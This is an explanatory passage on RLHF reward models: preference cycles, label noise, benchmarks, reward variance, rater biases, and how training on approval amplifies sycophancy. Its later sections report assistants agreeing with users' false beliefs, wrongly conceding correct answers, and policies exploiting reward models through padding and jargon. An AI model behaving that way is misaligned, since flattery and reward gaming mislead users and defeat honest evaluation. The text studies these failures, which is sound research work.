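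A single label records a 60-40 split in preferences as a clear win for one response. The reward model can recover the split only by averaging over many similar pairs, some of which were labeled the other way.

How often people prefer one answer to another is also a poor measure of how much the difference matters. An answer with one obvious typo might lose to the corrected version 95 times in 100, while a program with a hidden security flaw might lose to the safe version only 55 times in 100. The fitted reward gap would be 2.9 for the typo and 0.2 for the flaw.

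When two answers are equally good, training on the reward model's scores can make the policy strongly favour one of them. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good, but chance patterns in the data may leave "red" with a score half a point higher. With a beta of 0.1, a policy that began by giving both equally often would end up answering "red" about 150 times as often as "green".

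### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose raters prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. No set of scores can reproduce this, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C.

When the Bradley-Terry model fits such data as well as it can, each output's predicted wins equal its actual wins. With equally many comparisons of each pair, A wins 2/3 of those with B and 1/3 of those with C, so the best fit must satisfy

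sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) + sigmoid(r(A) − r(C)) = 2/3 + 1/3 = 1

The same equation holds for B and for C. Equal scores solve all three equations, since every sigmoid is then 1/2, and the only other solutions add the same constant to every score. The reward model therefore predicts 50% for each pair, however many comparisons it is trained on, although each pair has a clear favourite. Someone who remembered the favourites would predict 67% of the choices correctly. Any ranking of the three would predict at most 56%, because it must get one of the pairs the wrong way round.

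Combined preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. If three raters rank the outputs A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists have known this pattern since the eighteenth century as Condorcet's paradox, and it is one of the difficulties in making a single reward serve people with different values. One person can also produce a cycle by judging one pair on accuracy and the next on tone.

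Lambert traces the use of a single number to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem derives a utility function from a few conditions on preferences, one of which rules out cycles. Lambert thinks essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF.

The usual datasets make it hard to tell how common cycles are. A cycle needs at least three outputs for the same prompt, and many datasets have only two. InstructGPT's contractors saw four to nine, but they ranked them, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Cycles seem more likely when the choice is a matter of taste, as with three good poems, than when the answers differ plainly in quality.

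### When the right order is enough

Even without cycles, the Bradley-Terry model makes strong assumptions about preferences. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model implies that 88% prefer A to C, but the actual share may differ. Sun, Shen and Ton defend using the model in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* (2025), arguing that a reward model used to rank outputs doesn't have to get the probabilities right as long as it puts the outputs in the right order.

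The argument works best for best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring answer whatever the margin. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same choice as scores of 100, 2 and 1.9. In policy training, the margin matters. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers and a beta of 0.5, narrowing the margin from 1 to 0.1 would cut the better answer's share from 88% to 55%. The argument also doesn't apply where preferences form a cycle, because the answers then have no correct order to preserve.

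### How noisy labels limit measured accuracy

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred output the higher score. Raters disagree, so this share cannot reach 100%. When Bai, Jones and colleagues trained an early Anthropic assistant in 2022, the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. The contractors who compared outputs for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

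More recent figures come from small samples. In *Human or Synthetic?*, the two authors who checked the judge agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summaries, but with 50 comparisons per task, the margins of error are 11 and 14 points. In *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), three annotators compared 200 pairs and could not declare ties. GPT-4's labels matched theirs 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness.

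Agreement between raters sets bounds on a reward model's best possible accuracy. Suppose that in every pair each rater picks the more popular output with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a model that always picks the more popular output matches a rater's choice with probability p. If raters agree 73% of the time, p is about 0.84, so the best possible accuracy is about 84%.

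That case is optimistic. Raters may instead all agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. They would again agree 73% of the time, but no model could be expected to match more than 73% of their labels. A reward model that scores 73% against single human labels may therefore be as good as possible, or, in the optimistic case, it may have 11 points left to gain.

Lin and colleagues found that the noise is concentrated in pairs whose two responses a reward model scores similarly. They took 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. In the fifth of pairs with the widest score gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half the pairs, and 83% of these unanimous verdicts matched the human label. In the fifth with the narrowest gaps, GPT-4 split its votes more often.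 Lin and colleagues got better reward models and policies by training only on pairs with wide gaps, but this also removes the evidence about close calls.

Low scores can have causes other than noise. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, and none reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When they added four simple features (the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt), the best score rose to 0.84. A program can compute all four from the text, so the original models had missed patterns in it.

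### What a reward model learned from HH-RLHF

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) audited what a reward model had learned from the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. It compared two versions of a small reward model published by the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained with this dataset and one without it. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the outputs for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness, which the dataset was meant to teach, and 17 others such as eloquence and a positive tone. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the score when the prompt and the other features stayed the same.

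The dataset largely had the intended effect. Harmless outputs scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones without it and 2.09 points higher with it, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

Yet in 26% of the pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the output that the human had rejected. This figure covers all 160,800 pairs, although the paper's abstract ties it to the parts of the dataset where GPT-4 disagreed with the human labels. In 18% of all pairs, the model contradicted the human label both before and after training on the dataset. In the other 8%, training on the dataset changed the model from agreeing with the human label to contradicting it.

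The reward model was trained on these pairs, so unfamiliar material cannot explain the mismatches. Noisy labels probably explain many of them. GPT-4 rated the two outputs as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. Where it did rate them differently, its preference matched the human's in 86% of the pairs that both versions had ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both had ranked wrongly. So on the disputed pairs, independently trained models tended to agree with each other and not with the rater, which means that either the rater had made a mistake or the models shared a bias.

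This reward model's 74% accuracy is also consistent with noise. By the calculation above, 63% agreement between raters would limit accuracy to 75%. The match is rough because the 63% is agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, not among crowdworkers.

Some of the disagreement between reward models and human labels comes from wording rather than noise. Revel and colleagues had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only tone had a significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13% when the preferred output became less positive, and by about as much when the rejected output became more positive.

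### How researchers test reward models

Benchmarks reduce the problem of noisy labels by using answers whose quality someone can check. The first widely used one, RewardBench (2024), tested reward models on one good and one bad answer to each prompt. It soon lost much of its value as a guide, because *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF.

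Zhou and colleagues tested whether a reward model ranks the best answer in a list above every weaker one, which is closer to actual use than judging pairs and much harder. GPT-4o, the best model overall at the time, got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the lists.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built the successor to the original benchmark. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Outside the "ties" category, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. The checks depend on the category. A program tests whether an answer obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u", while two language models have to agree on whether an answer is factually accurate. For ties, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it earns more if the correct answers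 lie close together. Some of the 2025 scores were:

| Model | Average | Facts | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Staying on topic | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, 72B (judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
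| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The rows marked "judge" are language models given written instructions to assess answers. The highest-scoring model, from the Skywork project, is a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters. It was nearly perfect at spotting off-topic answers but much weaker on precise instructions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still used the benchmark but left out the ties because its judges had to pick one best answer. Using checkable answers makes the scores more reliable, but it also keeps the benchmark from covering matters of taste, which are a large part of what developers need reward models for.

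How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of the final outputs depends on how the developer uses the model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their test results, so the benchmark is a good guide for this use, called best-of-N sampling.

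Benchmark scores were a much weaker guide for policy training. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same starting policy with 17 different reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring between about 50 and 68 on the benchmark produced policies of roughly equal quality. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different model lineage than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

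### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

During training, the policy samples answers to a prompt, and the algorithm makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. If the policy's likely answers all have nearly the same score, training hardly changes the policy, even if the scores rank the answers perfectly.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) measures this spread as reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's outputs and their mean. If the policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, and a reward model scores the better one 2 and the other 1, the variance is 0.25. If the scores are 1.51 and 1.49, the model's accuracy is still 100%, but the variance is 0.0001 and the policy's initial gradient is 50 times smaller.

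Multiplying the scores by 50 would fix this example, and developers often rescale scores. But rescaling may not help when a reward model scores fluent answers far above gibberish and barely separates the fluent answers from one another. Standardizing the full range of scores still leaves the fluent answers close together, and a policy that never writes gibberish learns nothing from the wide gap between gibberish and fluent answers.

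Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount. The bound grows as the variance shrinks, rising tenfold when the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost wholly inaccurate one. Training is fast in the second case because the reward model scores a single good output far above everything else.

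To test this, they used the scores of a strong public reward model as a substitute for people's true preferences. They trained five weaker reward models on data labelled with those scores, and used each to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Those five ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own output pairs correctly, yet the policy improved much faster with them than with the perfectly accurate model. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, an imperfect reward model even worked better than the true scores.

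After one pass, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for variance and −0.40 for accuracy. The negative figure is partly due to the squeezed model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy matters more the longer training lasts, because with an imperfect reward model true quality levels off earlier and may then fall.

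A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on whose outputs researchers test it on. The reward model trained only on answers from an existing dataset got 76% of that dataset's pairs right but only 59% of pairs from the policy. Reward models with this gap trained policies poorly. Public benchmarks also use answers from models other than the policy, so they can miss the same weakness.

In their last experiment, Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, and the best choice changed from one policy to another. Training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was too inaccurate for true quality to rise with them. Before training, a developer can check for low variance and inaccuracy by sampling the policy's own answers, looking at how widely their scores spread, and having people judge some of the pairs.

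## Which biases of the raters does the reward model learn?

Fitting a reward model to people's choices assumes that they had preferences. Survey researchers have long doubted the same assumption about their respondents. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions on different occasions, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many seem to have answered without having an opinion, perhaps out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Many rating tasks give people no way to say that they have no preference.

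### Does a rating record a preference?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that RLHF has the same problem. They distinguish four kinds of response. A rater may have no attitude and give an arbitrary score. A rater may make up a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and might judge differently on another day. The score may be a measurement artefact, caused by a failure in the process, such as the rater not reading the answer. Or the rater may have a genuine preference, which stays roughly the same over time and when someone rewords the question.

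They looked for examples in PRISM, whose participants scored models' answers on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases the same person had scored an identical answer from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted these cases by hand:

| Kind of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
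| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with a user's political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

These counts cover only large discrepancies, so they don't show how many of all the ratings lack an underlying preference. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so greetings fell under "no attitude" almost by definition. PRISM's participants scored answers during whole conversations, so some of the repeats may have had a different context.

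The paper's own estimates of how common the discrepancies are vary widely. It reports in one place that 20% of 683 pairs of nearly identical PRISM prompts, each pair scored by the same person, had scores at least 15 points apart. In another place, it reports that 55% of about 44,000 such pairs did, using the same threshold for similarity.

Most reward models learn from comparisons rather than from scores like these. A rater who scores an answer 50 on Monday and 100 on Friday may still prefer it to a worse answer on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly better and clearly worse answers probably reflect stable preferences. They worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

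Inconsistent ratings do the most damage when they are skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, another dataset, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, about 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49. For a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, about 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. Over many raters, the differences in the software scores mostly cancel out, but those in the reactor scores don't, because one wording alarmed people more than the other. A model trained on the scores could learn to react to the wording.

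Checks for consistency also miss raters who reliably apply a different criterion from the one the developer intended. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each can still be consistent with their own earlier scores.

### What else does a consistency filter remove?

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how erratic each PluriHarms rater was. For each topic, they divided the variance of a rater's scores by the average variance of random selections from all that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied as much within a topic as across topics. When they split the raters at the median ratio, the more consistent half rated the prompts as more harmful by an average of 13.2 points.

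This figure is the gap between the two halves, although the abstract presents it as the effect of filtering. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The paper also reports that filtering raters by consistency flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, with a score of 50 dividing harmful from harmless. This figure comes from a simulation that drew five raters at a time. According to the appendix, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when only consistent raters voted and on 11 when only inconsistent raters did. The total of 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the reported figure is that sum, removing the inconsistent raters flips the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

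The filter may also remove careful raters, because it measures consistency by how little a rater's scores vary within a topic. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about hacking counts as more consistent than one who gives 10 to a student's question about software testing and 90 to a request for an attack plan, even though the second rater has paid more attention to what each prompt asks. This could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, since a rater who treats a whole topic as dangerous will give its prompts scores that are both high and similar.

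Another possibility is that the filter removes people with a more permissive view of harm, which would be a difference of values. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency among 97 raters, so the filter doesn't appear to single out one social group, though it could still single out people who hold a particular opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

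### How a surface feature becomes part of the score

Suppose two answers are equally good, 70% of raters split evenly between them, and the other 30% have no preference. If that 30% choose at random, each answer wins half the time and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0. If they all choose the longer answer, it wins 65% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting gap is 0.62. A policy that initially gave the two answers equally often would give the longer one 78% of the time after training on this reward with a beta of 0.5. With a beta of 0.1, it would do so more than 99% of the time.

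A reward model can also learn to reward a surface feature that no rater liked. If the better answers are usually longer, the model can learn to score length, which is easier to measure than whether an answer covers the question. A policy optimised against that score can then raise it by adding words without adding content.

The best-documented bias is a preference for longer text. Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that length accounted for part of people's preference for their model's summaries. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one based only on length, and the resulting policies still achieved most of the measured improvement from RLHF.

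Developers and evaluators have since tried to correct for length. Some developers, including Rufus-Air's, subtract a penalty for long answers from the score, but a penalty large enough to stop padding may also discourage useful detail. Evaluators can instead estimate which model would win if the answers were equally long. Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this adjustment raised the correlation between an automatic ranking of models and the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjustment corrects the comparison between finished models but doesn't change the reward model used to train them.

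### Padding, lists, jargon and vagueness

Testing whether a reward model favours length for its own sake requires answers that differ in length and little else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each of 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that both would include any general effect of GPT-4o's rewriting.

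The researchers scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public preference dataset from the Skywork project. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers recruited these people online but judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because those required knowledge of language technology.

The reward models gave the longer version the higher score in 60% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 34%, leaving out ties and split votes. The difference is well beyond the margin of error, so these reward models were still biased towards length, even though they were released after the problem was well known. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the pairs mainly test padding. They don't show that the reward models overvalue length that adds information.

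Jargon produced a similar gap. Reward models favoured the technical version in 48% of pairs, and people favoured it in 21%. Reward models also favoured vague, broad answers about 61% of the time, and their choice differed from the human one in more than half of those pairs.

With lists, by contrast, the reward models had learned a preference that raters really had. The models favoured the list version in nearly 90% of pairs, people did so about as often, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of cases. The raters may still have been wrong to prefer lists, since a list can hide the connections between the steps of an argument.

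The paper's examples do not fully separate the features. In the example of length, the longer answer also uses heavier vocabulary. In the example of vagueness, the vague answer has eight labelled headings, so part of its advantage may come from its format.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the training pairs. An answer with list formatting beat one without it 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. Jargon may win in ordinary data because answers that use it often contain more expertise. When GPT-4o added jargon without any expertise, people usually rejected the result, but the reward models still rewarded it about half the time. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

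Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't avoid the problem. When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the same pairs, their choices also differed from people's, most of all on length and vagueness.

These tests don't cover confident tone, which is harder to study because confidence is appropriate when an answer is right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write answers with varying degrees of assertiveness. People underestimated the number of factual errors in the more assertive answers. The study also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Raters who can't check the facts have little besides tone to judge by, so they may prefer a wrong answer in a firm tone to a correct one with caveats.

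### Biases that no rater put there

A reward model starts out as a language model, and training on comparisons changes only what the comparisons address. Associations it learned from its original text can still affect its scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama.

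One way to test a reward model for bias is to pose a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model scored forms of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored forms of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To test whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues took 263 words from a list that psychologists use to distinguish agency, such as success and ability, from communion, such as friendship and family. They used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest. For the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst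 thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

The reversal is important because a reward model might give high scores to common words, whatever the question. Some results did not reverse on a second word list, which covered moral concerns. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the greatest thing and as the worst. Gemma-based models did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity. Neither pattern can reflect a consistent valuation of the concepts behind the words. The results for agency, communion and care are more credible because they changed direction with the question.

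Christian and colleagues found the same difference between agency and communion in the language models themselves, before any reward training. They compared the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to 82 of the nouns. The difference appeared both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in those trained only to predict text.

They also used the relation behind DPO to calculate which reward would turn Gemma into Llama through training. The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities is misleading for words that neither model would ever use, so they multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. Among about 85,500 vocabulary items, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, and the gap generally widened as the models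 got larger.

In a further experiment, they trained their own reward models on both families with identical settings, varying the source and amount of preference data. The bias reappeared and was durable. One reason may be that ordinary comparisons rarely set one value against another. If hardly any pair requires a choice between freedom and love, the reward model's preference between them depends on what the language model had already learned.

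It is less clear how much this affects a finished assistant. Answering an abstract question in one word is an unusual task, and the highest-scoring words are evidence about the reward model, not about a policy trained with it. Still, a developer who chooses a base model for its performance may also be choosing some of the values in the reward.

### Tired or distressed raters

Sustained stress might also change a rater's choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that it could make raters prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over those that move on to advice. They have not measured this in any rater or model. They rely mainly on research and journalism about psychological strain in content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare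 outputs.

Their calculation shows how such an effect would reach the policy if it existed. Suppose that strained raters supply a fifth of the labels, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the more comforting of two equally good answers. The comforting answer would then win 53% of comparisons instead of 50%, and the reward model would score it 0.12 higher. With a beta of 0.1, training would make it 3.3 times as likely as the other answer. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not help, because strain would shift all their preferences in the same direction.

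Raters who share conditions would also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is also illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF raters.

The most direct test would track whether individual raters increasingly choose validating answers as they see more distressing material, but only the companies and their contractors have the records it requires. A test should also separate the effect of strain on raters from the effect of changes in the prompts, since validation may suit a run of prompts about grief. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead plan a pilot on three public versions of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, saved at successive stages of its training. They would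 use 200 prompts, with five answers to each, to check whether they can measure the predicted style reliably. The pilot can't show where the style came from. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used to train the second version, so any increase in the style at that stage could have come from GPT-4o rather than from human raters.

### How well the remedies work

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a correction that uses extra comparisons. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The preferred answer remained preferred, so the new pair taught the reward model that the feature does not rescue a worse answer. They used 500 to 1,000 of these counterfactual pairs for each feature. The table gives the changes after further training, in percentage points:

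| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −30 | −23 |
| Jargon | −26 | −17 |
| Length | −15 | −3 |
| List formatting | −10 | +5 |
| Agreement with the user | −8 | +4 |

Each feature had only about 100 test pairs, and only vagueness and jargon showed changes in disagreement larger than chance would explain. The reward models had scored lists and agreement with the user no more favourably than people did, so lowering those scores moved the models further from human judgement. The corrected models favoured longer answers less often, but they still disagreed with people about when the longer answer was better.

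Correcting length, jargon and vagueness together brought the preference for jargon to about 23%, close to the human 21%. The preference for length fell from 60% to 45%, closing a little over half of the gap with humans. Average scores on the original RewardBench stayed almost the same, but high scores on that benchmark had proved a poor predictor of results after RLHF. The experiment did not include training a policy with the corrected reward models, so it doesn't show how much padding or jargon would disappear from actual answers. The method also requires the developer to know which feature to look for.

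Collecting better data would address the problem earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of the items twice, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also suggest rewording some items, adding an "unsure" option, and replacing broad terms such as "helpful" with specific criteria and examples. They did not test whether any of these steps improves a reward model.

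In the Skywork project, which comes closest to measuring the effect of better instructions, giving annotators a description of a good answer helped only a little. Most of the gain came from letting them check the answers with search and language models.

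## Why does training on people's approval make models flatter them?

The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested overvalued padding and jargon, but they favoured agreement with the user no more than people did. The bias towards agreement may therefore start with people, since raters and users sometimes choose an answer because it takes the user's side. A model trained on those choices can become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters a user when an accurate or well-judged answer would not.

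### The first evidence

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it, and harsher feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. If the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the researchers said they didn't think a correct answer was right and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

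Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in human preference comparisons. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, had GPT-4 label how the two answers differed on 23 features, and fitted a regression to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

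Optimising answers against the reward model used for Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The same reward model picked more truthful answers in best-of-N sampling when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation it was scoring, so it could distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores showed. It remained unclear when training would make a policy more sycophantic and when it would make it less so.

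### From a biased choice to a biased reward

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which training on approval increases flattery. Suppose a user states a false belief, for example that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. Some possible answers agree with the user and the others correct the mistake. Comparing two agreeing answers, or two corrections, gives no information about whether raters prefer agreement to correction. The bias comes from the mixed pairs, in which a rater chooses between an agreeing answer and a correcting one.

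Shapira and colleagues measure the bias as an average of log-odds:

bias = average over mixed pairs of log[P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred)]

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the corrections. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

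Agreement can win most comparisons with corrections and still earn a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of the comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning, which correspond to the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model, are −0.09 because the absurd answers' very low odds outweigh the others' slight advantage. When the choices don't fit that model, the bias and the learned reward gap can have opposite signs, unless the bias is large compared with the error in the fit.

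Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user for two reasons. They may find such answers kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief, so the answer looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second reason is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as users do when they press thumbs-up.

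### How training multiplies agreement

Policy training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/beta) and then rescales. If agreeing answers have higher rewards, their multiplier is larger and their share grows. Shapira and colleagues use the symbol beta for the inverse, the strength of optimisation. With beta as the penalty weight, as before, their theorem reads:

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(r/beta)) / Z

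A is 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, computed over the reference policy's answers. Z is the same rescaling term as before and equals the average multiplier. Training makes the policy more sycophantic on a prompt exactly when answers that agree with the false belief have larger multipliers, on average, than answers that correct it.

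Suppose that the reference policy agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and that every agreeing answer scores beta higher than every correction. The multiplier for an agreeing answer is then e, or about 2.72, times that for a correction. The shares of 0.30 and 0.70 become 0.82 and 0.70, and after rescaling the policy agrees 54% of the time. The formula gives the same result. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1), or 0.36, and dividing it by a Z of 1.52 gives a rise of 24 percentage points.

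A very slight bias among raters is enough to cause this. With a beta of 0.1, the gap in the example is only 0.1, which the reward model learns if raters choose the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time.

Training can reduce agreement just as well. If corrections score higher by beta, agreement falls from 30% to 14%. A policy that already gives the correct facts almost every time changes little either way. For example, a 1% rate of agreement would rise to only 2.7% if agreement scored higher by beta.

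Under weak optimisation, the difference in average score between agreeing answers and corrections determines whether agreement rises or falls. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high scores can determine it instead. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. The average correction scores 0.5, and under weak optimisation, at a beta of 5, agreement rises from 30% to 31%. Under stronger optimisation, at a beta of 1, it falls to 7%, because the best corrections now have a multiplier of 148. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high scores could make agreement rise even if corrections scored higher on average.

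Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, but it weights an answer by its rank among the policy's outputs instead of by its exponential reward. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction and the policy agrees 30% of the time, best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer 76% of the time.

### Which way real reward models lean

The theorem doesn't show how often actual reward models favour agreement, so Shapira and colleagues measured it. They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first and corrected the mistake. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

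The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, while corrective answers scored higher on the majority. Agreeing answers scored higher slightly more often after challenges such as "Are you sure?" than after suggested answers, and the largest reward model favoured them about as often as the smallest.

Next they tested whether this tilt in the reward model predicts behaviour. They sampled N answers from a separate Llama 3 policy and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on prompts where it scored correction higher. Over the full set of prompts, the policy was more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

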